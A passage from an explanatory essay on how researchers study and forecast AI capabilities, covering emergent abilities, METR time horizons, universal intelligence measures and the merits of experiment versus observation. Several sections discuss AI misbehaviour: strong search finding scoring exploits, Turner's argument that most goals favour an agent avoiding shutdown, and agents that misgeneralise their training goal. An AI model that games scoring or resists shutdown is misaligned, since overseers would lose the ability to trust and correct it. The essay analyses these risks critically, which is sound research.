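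Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the task. If a task has ten steps that must all be correct, and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole task right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per step rises steadily, but success on the whole task rises more than fivefold. A researcher who measured the steps could notice that the per-step error rate was halving, expect it to fall to 0.025 next, and forecast a success rate of 0.975¹⁰, or 0.78. A researcher who scored only complete answers would see no progress between models with per-step accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6, because both would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

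Critics have objected to some of the smoother measures, including one that gives partial credit according to how many characters of an answer are wrong. If the correct sum is 4,072, an answer of 4,082 scores as nearly right, but somebody who needs the sum can't use it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues on these grounds that the measure rewards answers that look similar to the right one, and questions whether it reflects reasoning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the dispute is partly about what counts as having mastered a task.

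Some jumps remain even when the measure is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice tests by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, instead of by the share of correct answers. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. On this evidence, loss is a better guide than size to when an ability will appear, but a researcher whose models all have losses above the threshold still can't tell where it is.

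Chance also affects a model's abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) took small models that had learned addition from different random starting weights and tested them on numbers of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even on a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed language models with 14 to 410 million weights through training, using ten random starts for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task.

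These findings could explain why averages are easier to forecast than single models. Suppose that 10 per cent of small models and 60 per cent of large ones learn a skill, depending on their starting weights. The average over many models rises smoothly with size, although each model either has the skill or lacks it. A developer that trains its largest model only once sees only one of those two outcomes. Schaeffer's explanation therefore accounts for some sudden abilities, but it doesn't make the others predictable.

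### METR's time horizons

A different kind of extrapolation skips the loss and follows the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. For each model it fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, so METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much faster.

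| Model | Release or evaluation | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the growth.

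In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to about 3.3 hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The January table gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

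Forecasts depend heavily on the year from which the trend is measured. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At the recent rate of 89 days per doubling, models would reach a working month about 11 months after Opus 4.6, in early 2027. At 196 days per doubling, they would take about two years. The recent trend has fitted recent models better, but it covers less time and could reflect a temporary burst of progress.

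METR's tasks are now too easy to show which of the trends is right. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its set contains too few tasks that long, and in June 2026 it said that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. When a model completes nearly everything in the set, the fitted horizon depends heavily on the few tasks it fails. Longer tasks would help, but METR would need to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

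The measure is also a weaker guide to reliability than it may seem. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 80 per cent horizon is only 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would be 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 4 hours. Real tasks often have unclear goals and depend on other people, so a trend in well-defined software problems may not apply to them.

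### Forecasts checked against results

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. The result was 50.3 per cent, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5. But they overestimated progress at recognising images subtly altered to fool a network.

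In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave an average chance of 2.3 per cent that it would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

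These misses are good evidence that forecasters have been too cautious about benchmarks, especially in mathematics. But the misses are less independent than they appear, because one advance in how models reason can raise many scores at once. They also don't show that people underestimate AI's effects on everyday life, which depend on far more than test scores.

### What a stronger system might find

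All these extrapolations assume that future systems will differ from present ones mainly in degree. Shimi gives a reason to doubt this. A system that searches harder for ways to achieve a goal can make very rare outcomes likely, so the average behaviour of present systems may be a poor guide to future ones.

Suppose that one in 10,000 possible solutions to a task exploits a scoring error to get the highest score. A system that tries 100 random solutions will find such an exploit only about 1 per cent of the time. A system that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. A researcher who tested only the weaker system could easily conclude that systems hardly ever exploit the error.

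Shimi adds that a capable system may respond to a correction by finding another route to the same result. He compares this to cancer, where a drug that blocks one of a tumour's signals can lead the tumour to rely on another. The two arguments show that researchers should vary how hard a system searches, and should worry more about a rare failure if it becomes common as the search gets longer. They don't show that a particular future system will behave badly.

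### A mathematical measure of intelligence

Researchers who reason about idealised agents start by asking how a perfect decision-maker would behave. The best-known definition of intelligence in this tradition, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent could be a person, an animal or a program. At each step it takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Almost any game or test fits this description.

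The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing an action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
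- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores 0.1. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler one and 0.9 in the other scores about 0.078, although its total reward is higher.

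IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. A program that just kept a table of which actions had brought rewards would score higher, since it would do slightly better than chance in a huge number of environments. This matches the ordinary distinction between general ability and special skill.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Somebody who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to cover a wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Under simplicity weighting, the situations people want AI systems to handle, such as running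 a hospital, would have almost no weight because they are not simple.

As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a researcher would have to run every shorter program and see what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. The score also covers infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates the score by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated programs.

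### The choice of reference machine

A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Changing the machine changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine's language to the other's. This makes little difference when compressing a million bits of data. But the intelligence formula weights each environment by 2^−K, where K is its complexity, so adding 10 bits to K divides the weight by about 1,000.

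Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can overturn the whole ranking. AIXI scores highest under a given machine. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. If AIXI's first action is to go left, we can describe an environment that never rewards an agent that starts by going left and gives any other agent the maximum reward. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Measured with that machine, the same agent scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999.

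By a similar argument, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also showed that an AIXI built around a badly chosen machine can be nearly as unintelligent as possible when measured using another machine. It may start with a strong belief that departing from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever, so it never tries anything that would disprove this.

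Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine to use instead. Requiring short translations to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of standard is also arbitrary.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making the agent explore more can partly solve the problem of bad starting beliefs. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed this way has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Such an agent would learn by the kind of repeated trial that Shimi thinks people can't risk with powerful AI.

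The measure still helps make the word "general" precise and show which assumptions a definition needs. But it can't rank real systems until someone chooses a machine, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one machine to another.

### From ideal agents to real ones

Idealised agents have influenced alignment more through arguments about what they would want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paper clips would both fail if somebody turned them off.

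Alex Turner and colleagues expressed this mathematically. In a simplified example, an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, there is a 90 per cent chance that the top-ranked outcome is one of those nine. So for most possible goals, a perfect agent would avoid being switched off.

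Turner's theorem is sound, but applying it to real systems takes two further assumptions. The first is that the agent pursues a fixed goal nearly perfectly, but current models often behave inconsistently when researchers reword their instructions. The second is that the agent's goal is like a random draw from the possible ones, but developers try hard to train models towards the small share of goals under which they would accept being switched off. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about errors in training, rather than a description of what training produces. Even a small error could be serious, because most of the neighbouring goals may favour staying on. Shutdown experiments on current models can test whether small errors have this effect.

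### An inference from evolution

People and animals are the only generally intelligent systems that anyone has been able to study for long, so alignment researchers often draw on biology. One well-known inference starts from the difference between what evolution selected for and what people want. Evolution favours genes that get copied, but people don't spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible. They want things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, such as sweet food and sex, and many now use contraception.

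Training similarly adjusts a network towards whatever earns a high reward. An AI system might therefore acquire goals that were correlated with reward during training, and keep pursuing them in new conditions where the correlation no longer holds. As in the human case, nobody would notice the difference between the goals and the reward until the conditions changed.

Critics object that human evolution is a single case, and that evolution and training work too differently for the comparison to be strong evidence. Evolution acts on the genome, which holds about 6 billion bits of information, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes can't specify those connections one by one, so people acquire most of their specific desires by learning during life. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, so it may control what the network learns much more closely. Developers can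 also look for unwanted behaviour during training and change the rewards, which evolution could not do.

According to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, an analogy like this one is safe when the details it leaves out make no difference to the question. For example, an engineer wiring a house can ignore whether the electricity comes from a coal plant or a nuclear plant, because it obeys the same equations either way. Here the question is how closely a selection process controls the goals of what it produces, and the omitted details, such as whether the process adjusts genes or connections, probably make a difference.

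The comparison with evolution is therefore useful for forming hypotheses, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely they are. Researchers have confirmed that the effect can occur in artificial systems. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents had played well throughout training, and nobody could have told from their rewards that they had learned to go right instead of to find the coin.

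## How the cases compare, and whether experiment is the better method

The table below rates the eight cases on the six properties and gives the method that did most of the work in each.

| Case | Access | Separability | Instances | Stability | Measurability | Low reactivity | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | Almost none | High for orbits | One solar system, billions of stars | High | High | Yes | Observation, with laboratory physics and models |
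| Smoking and lung cancer | Blocked by ethics | Fairly high, as smoking dominated | Millions of people | Fairly high | High for deaths, rougher for smoking | Mostly | Observation of large groups |
| Climate | Little control | Partial | One | Changing | High for temperature, lower for haze | Yes | Models checked against records |
| Computer chip | Complete | Low | Unlimited copies | Complete | Exact for voltages, none for function | Yes | The engineers' design; experiments added little |
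| General intelligence in people | Limited by ethics | Low | Millions of people | Moderate | Disputed | Partly | Correlations between test scores, with natural experiments |
| Inside of neural networks | Complete for anyone with the weights | Partial | Many small networks, few large ones | Complete after training | Exact numbers, disputed meaning | Mostly | Experiment |
| General ability in AI systems | High | Low | Hundreds of models, many related | Low, as new models replace old ones | Disputed | Not for some models | Standard tests |
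| AI systems that do not exist yet | None | Unknown | None | Unknown | No agreed quantity | Unknown | Extrapolation, theory and present systems |

The ratings are rough, and some depend on the question. A researcher who wants to know how far the climate will warm has only one climate to study, while a researcher who studies storms has many storms to compare.

Access did not determine how much researchers learned about these systems. The stars are among the hardest to reach, yet astronomers worked out the source of sunlight and the law behind the planets' orbits without touching a star or a planet. The chip is among the easiest to access, but Jonas and Kording disabled each of its transistors and still could not have explained from their results how it adds two numbers.

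Part of the reason is that Jonas and Kording were asking a harder kind of question. Kepler wanted to predict where Mars would be, while they wanted to know what procedure the chip's parts carry out. If prediction had been the goal, the chip study would have been a complete success, because the simulation gives every voltage at every moment. Astronomers also had rival explanations that predicted different results, as with the two neutrino counts at Sudbury. Removing a transistor was a perfectly controlled intervention, but it did not decide between two accounts of how the chip works.

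Across the eight cases, progress matched how separable the influences were more closely than how much access researchers had to the subject. Researchers got furthest where one influence was much stronger than the rest or worked the same way in isolation, as with the Sun's gravity, cigarettes, and carbon dioxide in a tube. They disagree most about intelligence and language models, where many parts work together. Eight cases chosen for their contrasts are too few to establish this pattern. They also can't show whether observation or experiment is better, because both the subject and the method change from case to case.

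### Three arguments for experiment

The philosopher Ian Hacking denied that astronomy is a natural science, partly because he thought experimenters create phenomena while astronomers can only "save" them, an old expression for finding a theory that fits what people have seen. Boyd and Matthiessen quote this distinction from a 1989 paper. Laser beams, for example, are created phenomena because physicists produce them reliably and people hardly ever encounter them in nature. Hacking also thought that the best reason to believe in something invisible, such as an electron, is that physicists can use it to affect something else, which nobody can do with a distant galaxy.

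The history of spectral lines gives him some support. Astronomers correctly inferred the existence of helium from an unfamiliar line in sunlight. They also saw unfamiliar green lines in glowing clouds of gas and attributed them to another new element, nebulium, but in 1927 the physicist Ira Bowen showed that the lines came from oxygen that had lost two electrons. It took work on atoms to tell which inference was right. That is a good reason to check such inferences in another way, but not to deny that astronomy is a science.

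Sandell (2010), in *Astronomy and Experimentation*, argues that Hacking did not adequately defend his link between experimenting on things and believing in them. She also argues, from a close look at what an experimenter manipulates, that astronomers do experiment even by his own account. In the neutrino studies, Raymond Davis tested his tank with a neutron source but did nothing to the Sun, and the KamLAND physicists did not run the reactors whose antineutrinos they counted. Whether these studies were experiments depends on whether manipulating the detector is enough.

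Okasha (2011), in *Experiment, Observation, and the Confirmation of Laws*, gives a more precise argument about general laws of the form "all Fs are G". He treats a scientist's confidence in a law as a probability, which she updates on everything she learns. Suppose she adds salt to pure water to test whether all impure water boils above 100 °C. Before she heats the sample, she already knows it is impure, so if the law is true, the sample must boil above 100 °C. If it does, her confidence in the law must rise.

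Someone testing the law that all meteorites that reach the ground are more than 5 centimetres wide can't make a meteorite land. When he comes across a large one, he learns two things at once, that it is a meteorite and that it is large. The law did not predict that he would find a meteorite, so the discovery need not make the law more probable.

An example of a law can fail to support it, as a case adapted from the statistician I. J. Good shows. A birdwatcher knows that she is in one of two forests. The first has 100 ravens, all black, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. Each forest also has a million other birds. If the first bird she sees is a black raven, she is probably in the second forest, because black ravens are about ten times as common there. The sighting should therefore make her less confident that all the ravens in her forest are black.

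Now suppose that she picks a raven at random and then looks at its colour. The raven is certain to be black in the first forest and has a 1,000/1,001 chance of being black in the second. A black raven therefore favours the first forest, as Okasha's argument requires, but it multiplies the odds by only 1.001. The argument establishes which hypothesis the result supports, but not how strongly. A test gives a hypothesis strong support only if its result would be unlikely under the rival hypotheses.

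The birdwatcher also gets this benefit without doing anything to the birds. Okasha accepts this, and gives the example of an ornithologist who visits a sanctuary that contains only ravens. He also discusses Arthur Eddington, who sailed to the island of Príncipe in 1919 to observe stars near the Sun during a total solar eclipse, because Einstein had predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend their light. Okasha chooses to call both cases experiments, since each researcher deliberately got into a position where the result would count as evidence.

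Boyd and Matthiessen reply that every observational science they know of does this. If Eddington's expedition was an experiment, then so was Galle's search for Neptune, and the argument shows only that planned research is better than chance discovery. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, adds that many experimenters don't create the first property either. For example, researchers who want to know whether socially intelligent animals also reason well about causes choose an animal that earlier studies have shown to be socially intelligent, and test its causal reasoning.

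Currie and Levy cite Okasha, but their main argument is that experiments can supply more evidence, in finer detail. An experimenter can produce a particular setting and then try settings on either side of it, while an observer has to make do with the settings that occur. They allow that nature may sometimes act like "an extremely busy scientist" and supply plenty of finely varied cases, but they think this is extremely rare. Their claim is also narrower than Hacking's, since it covers only successful experiments that test hypotheses, and they don't regard observational scientists as any less scientific.

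### The case against a general ranking

Defenders of experiment usually say it is better when everything else is equal. Boyd and Matthiessen ask what "everything else" includes. If an experiment and an observational study of the same thing produce equally plentiful, detailed and relevant data, it is hard to see what the physical manipulation adds. If the experiment's data are better, their quality explains its advantage, and an observational study with equally good data would do as well.

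One could answer that some data can come only from experiments. Astronomers would surely learn more about the ring-shaped galaxies that collisions produce if they could crash galaxies into each other. Boyd and Matthiessen don't dispute this, but they think it is useless as advice because nobody choosing a method can run such an experiment.

They suggest judging a method by three other features. The first is how clearly the signal stands out from random noise. Nuclear reactors supply many more neutrinos than distant exploding stars, but also more noise, so the better source depends on what a physicist is looking for.

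The second is how well researchers understand the background, meaning unwanted contributions from known sources. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects neutrinos by the flashes of light they occasionally cause in a cubic kilometre of ice. P-ONE, a larger detector proposed for the Pacific Ocean, should catch more neutrinos. But sea creatures also give off light, so P-ONE will be an improvement only if physicists can allow for this light.

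The third feature is the range of conditions a study covers and how well researchers can tell those conditions apart. Someone who studies life only on Earth learns less about where life can form than someone who could also study other planets. Experimenters can often improve all three features by manipulating things, which Boyd and Matthiessen think is why good experiments succeed. But a better telescope, a measurement of the background or a wider survey can improve them too.

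These features explain several of the cases well. The link between smoking and lung cancer was a strong signal, Cornfield's calculation limited how much of it a hidden trait could explain, and the doctors' smoking ranged from none to heavy. The supposed benefit of hormone therapy was a weaker signal against a background that researchers had measured poorly.

Signal, background and range of conditions explain less about the chip study. Jonas and Kording had a perfect signal and no unexplained background. Their range of conditions was narrow, since they studied the chip only as it started up three games, but recording a thousand games would not have led them to look for an adder. Boyd and Matthiessen define a better method as one that reliably distinguishes between more of the hypotheses in question. This definition assumes that researchers already have some hypotheses, and the chip study mostly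 lacked them.

Currie and Levy could reply that the three features are largely what control provides. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what good evidence looks like, but disagree about how often researchers can get it without intervening. This is a factual question, but neither side has counted the cases in which researchers have done so.

In medicine, a 2014 review by Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, brought together comparisons of randomised trials with observational studies of the same treatments. The estimated effects differed by about 8 per cent on average, which could have been chance. This is evidence against a large general advantage for trials. However, large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and a patient deciding about hormones needs to know the effect of that particular treatment.

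### Two structures that a trial cannot separate

Boyd and Matthiessen also claim that observation can sometimes distinguish two causal structures when an intervention cannot. Their example comes from *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 2000). In Boyd and Matthiessen's summary, X causes Y in one structure, and X and Y have an unmeasured common cause in the other. Read literally, this is a mistake, because intervening on X easily separates the two structures. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking had no effect on cancer, making people smoke would not raise their cancer rate.

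In the original example, the first factor causes the second in both structures. The book uses letters, but the structures are easier to follow in terms of smoking:

- Smoking causes lung cancer, and a gene also makes people more likely to smoke and to get lung cancer.
- Smoking causes lung cancer by two routes, one of them through an unmeasured change in the body, and there is no such gene.

If researchers decide who smokes, the gene no longer affects who smokes. Under either structure, the people assigned to smoke get more cancer, so the trial's results can't show which structure is correct.

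Observers can do so if they know of something that affects smoking and has no other connection with cancer. A cigarette tax might be an example, so they could compare people who smoke the same amount in a high-tax region and a low-tax region. If the gene does not exist, both groups should get cancer at the same rate, because only the smoking matters. If it does exist, people who smoke despite a high tax are more likely to carry it. For example, suppose half of each population carries the gene, and 80 per cent of carriers and 40 per cent of other people smoke under the low tax. Carriers then make up 67 per cent of smokers. If the high tax reduces those figures to 60 and 10 per cent, carriers make up 86 per cent of smokers, who should therefore get more cancer than equally heavy smokers in the low-tax region.

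The example is correct in this form, but it shows only a narrow advantage for observation. Observers must know that the tax affects cancer only through smoking, or else measure a suitable set of further variables. Researchers could often distinguish the structures by combining a trial with ordinary records, since the gene would make cancer more common among people who chose to smoke than among people assigned to smoke. The structures also don't differ on whether smoking causes cancer, which is the question most people care about.

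Spirtes and colleagues also describe an advantage of experiments, which can show how large a real effect is even when a hidden common cause is also at work. Their method for predicting the effect's size from observations fails in this case, although the size can still be calculated if the relationships are linear and something like the tax is available.

They also warn that random assignment can show that a treatment had an effect without showing which part of the treatment caused it. Suppose researchers could assign people to smoke, and an unnoticed chemical in the cigarette paper caused all the cancer. The assigned smokers would get more cancer, and the researchers would wrongly blame the tobacco smoke. To find the actual cause, they would need to vary the paper separately.

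### Questions studied in both ways

The fairest comparisons come from questions that researchers have studied by both experiment and observation. The case of hormone therapy favours experiment, because the Women's Health Initiative trials did not find the large benefit that observational studies had reported.

Smoking gives the opposite result. Spirtes and colleagues describe how the statistician Philip Burch still disputed the link between smoking and cancer in 1983, citing the first randomised trials of programmes to reduce smoking. Those trials had found either no benefit or slightly more deaths. Anyone who ranked every trial above every observational study would have had to agree with him.

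Those trials were weakened, as is usual, because many people ignore advice to quit. Suppose that 30 per cent of the advised group and 20 per cent of the other group quit, and that quitting halves the risk of death from lung cancer. The advised group's death rate is then (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 94 per cent of the other group's. To distinguish a 6 per cent difference from chance, researchers would need roughly 2,400 lung cancer deaths in each group. The Lung Health Study, a later North American trial, persuaded many more people to quit and found fewer deaths from all causes after about 14 years. The early trials had random assignment but a very weak signal, which supports Boyd and Matthiessen's way of judging studies.

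Mikhalevich uses the physician John Snow's work to show that observation can identify a cause. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets. One took it from a part of the Thames polluted with sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Neighbours had much the same income and breathed the same air, so the water was the obvious difference. Mikhalevich points out that the results would have meant the same thing if Snow had assigned the water himself.

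Mikhalevich concludes that intervention has mainly practical advantages. Researchers don't have to wait for events to happen, and they can study things that may never occur by themselves, such as particles made in a collider. Her main example is Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth's study of baboons in Botswana. After years of observation, they believed that baboons understood which members of the troop outranked which, but the animals might only have learned to associate certain sounds. Cheney and Seyfarth spliced recordings so that a high-ranking baboon seemed to give in to a low-ranking one. Bystanders looked towards the loudspeaker for longer than when the calls fitted the hierarchy. Mikhalevich argues that natural reversals of rank would have provided the same evidence, given enough luck and time.

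This probably underrates the experiment. A high-ranking baboon that gives in to a low-ranking one may be ill or injured, or may have lost a fight, and that might be why the bystanders look longer. In the recording, Cheney and Seyfarth changed who seemed to be giving in to whom, and no animal was ill. They could have observed more reversals by waiting longer, but each would have had its own cause.

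Mikhalevich also wants to widen the word "experiment" to cover any study in which researchers deliberately position themselves to isolate a phenomenon. She worries that funding and prestige go to fields regarded as experimental, which may push researchers towards unsuitable interventions. The worry is reasonable, but the wider meaning would hide how researchers justified their comparisons, which readers need to know. Snow had to argue that the two sets of houses were alike, whereas somebody who had assigned the water at random could have calculated how much they were likely to differ.

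On this evidence, Boyd and Matthiessen are right that no general rule ranks experiment first. Currie and Levy's argument is strongest where many influences have effects of similar size and nobody knows them all, as is usual in medicine and psychology.

### Twenty questions with nature

Researchers who can experiment still have to decide which experiments to run. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell complained about how psychologists did this. He admired the individual conference papers he had been asked to comment on. He also listed about 60 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and about two dozen either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. But he doubted that the answers would ever add up to a theory of the mind.

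In Twenty Questions, 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one object from 2²⁰, or about a million, because each answer stays true whatever the next question is. Experiments lose this advantage when factors interact. Suppose a psychologist studies 20 factors that can each be present or absent. If she changes one factor at a time, starting from the same standard set-up each time, she tests 21 of about a million possible combinations. If people search their memory of short lists one way and long lists another, her result holds only for the lists she used.

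Newell suggested building complete models of how a person performs a task, studying one complicated task such as chess in depth, or building a single program that could do many tasks. Each would force researchers to make their separate findings fit together.

Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues proposed a different remedy, integrative experiment design, in 2022. They discuss whether groups perform better than individuals. Studies disagree, but they also use different tasks, group sizes and rewards, so nobody can tell which of these differences matters. Almaatouq and colleagues would first list the ways in which such experiments can vary, and treat every possible experiment as a point in a space defined by those variations. They would then run many experiments spread across the space, and judge each theory by how well it predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

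Joshua Peterson and colleagues had already done something like this for decisions about risk. In 2021 they published people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier studies had used. This let them compare a wide range of theories on the same data. They found that how people weigh prizes and probabilities depends on which gambles they are comparing, which a study of a few dozen pairs could easily have missed.

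The approach needs experiments that are cheap and quick, so it suits online surveys and small neural networks much better than medical trials. It also can't include a factor that nobody has listed. A plan to test AI models on ARC-AGI-3 might easily have listed the model and the game as factors but left out the harness's memory settings, which greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score.

### Finding the variables that make the rest irrelevant

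Almost anything could in principle affect the result of an experiment, including the researcher's shoes and the position of the Moon. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021) that science is possible because a few variables often make all the others irrelevant. Someone who wants to predict how fast a sled will be going at the bottom of a hill may need only the height and shape of the hill, the friction of the snow and the resistance of the air. Once she knows these, the colour of the sled and the day of the week tell her nothing more. In terms of probability,

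P(result | the few variables, everything else) = P(result | the few variables)

Researchers can check this without listing everything else. If they hold the few variables fixed and keep getting the same result while other things change, those other things are probably irrelevant. If the result varies, they have left out a variable that matters. Herschel reasoned in much the same way about effects that fail to recur.

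When one missing variable is responsible, it can be easy to find. Suppose a reaction works in one laboratory and fails in another, and there are 1,000 differences between them. The second laboratory copies half of the differences from the first. If the reaction now works, the important difference is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Halving the remaining candidates each time, as in twenty questions, finds it in about ten steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if the reaction needs two of the differences together, and they fall in opposite halves, copying either half alone will fail, so this simple search won't find them.

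Wentworth's account describes the successes better than the hard cases. Given a planet's position, its velocity and the pull of the Sun, almost nothing else matters for predicting its orbit. Nobody has found a similarly short list of variables that predicts a large language model's answers or a person's score on a reasoning test, and there may not be one.

A variable can also look irrelevant because it has never changed much. A cook who has always lived by the sea finds that pure water boils at 100 °C in every pot and on every stove. She has no reason to put air pressure on her list of relevant variables until she boils water on a mountain. The wide sampling that Almaatouq and colleagues recommend is a good way to find such missing variables, so the two proposals work well together.

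### Choosing experiments at random

Most scientists choose experiments with a theory in mind. Marina Dubova and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation to test whether this is wise. Simulated scientists tried to learn a hidden pattern that the researchers had set and therefore knew exactly. The simulated scientists repeatedly chose an experiment, recorded the result, revised their theories and learned from one another. Some chose experiments to confirm their current theory, some to refute it, and some because their theories disagreed about the result. Others chose at random.

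Those who chose experiments at random formed the best theories of the hidden pattern. The others often appeared to succeed because their theories explained their own data well, but those theories badly misrepresented the pattern. Their experiments had produced less varied or less representative data, which were easier to explain.

Suppose, for example, that a plant given w litres of water a week grows by w(10 − w) millimetres. A gardener who believes that more water means more growth tries 1, 2, 3 and 4 litres, and gets 9, 16, 21 and 24 millimetres. The straight line 5w + 5 fits these results to within 1 millimetre, which looks like strong support for her theory. But at 9 litres the line predicts 50 millimetres of growth, and the plant grows by only 9. If she had chosen her amounts at random between 0 and 10 litres, she would probably have discovered that too much water reduces growth.

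Trying to refute a theory also did worse than random choice, which is more surprising because many scientists regard refutation as the ideal. One likely reason is that a search for failures collects too many unusual cases, and a theory fitted to them may describe ordinary cases badly.

The result is a useful warning, but how well a simulation applies to science depends on its assumptions. Random choice has an advantage when the aim is to describe a whole pattern, because a random sample tends to resemble the whole. But scientists often care about one part of the pattern, such as the doses of a drug that doctors might prescribe. Some real experiments are also far more informative than others. A total solar eclipse is visible from a given place about once in 375 years on average, so Eddington would almost certainly have learned nothing about the bending of starlight by observing on random days.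 He needed Einstein's theory to know when and where to look.

Random choice also requires a range to choose from. The gardener would see the decline with random amounts only if the range went above 5 litres. Davis could not have counted all three types of neutrino by randomly varying his tank of cleaning fluid, because the tank could detect only one type. Jonas and Kording avoided favouring any theory by disabling every transistor in turn, but this did not lead them to a good theory.

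Researchers could test the idea on real problems by choosing half their experimental conditions at random and the other half according to what the current theory makes most interesting. They would build a separate theory from each half, then see which better predicted a third set of results that neither theory had used. Small neural networks would be a good place to start, because a single experiment on one can take seconds.
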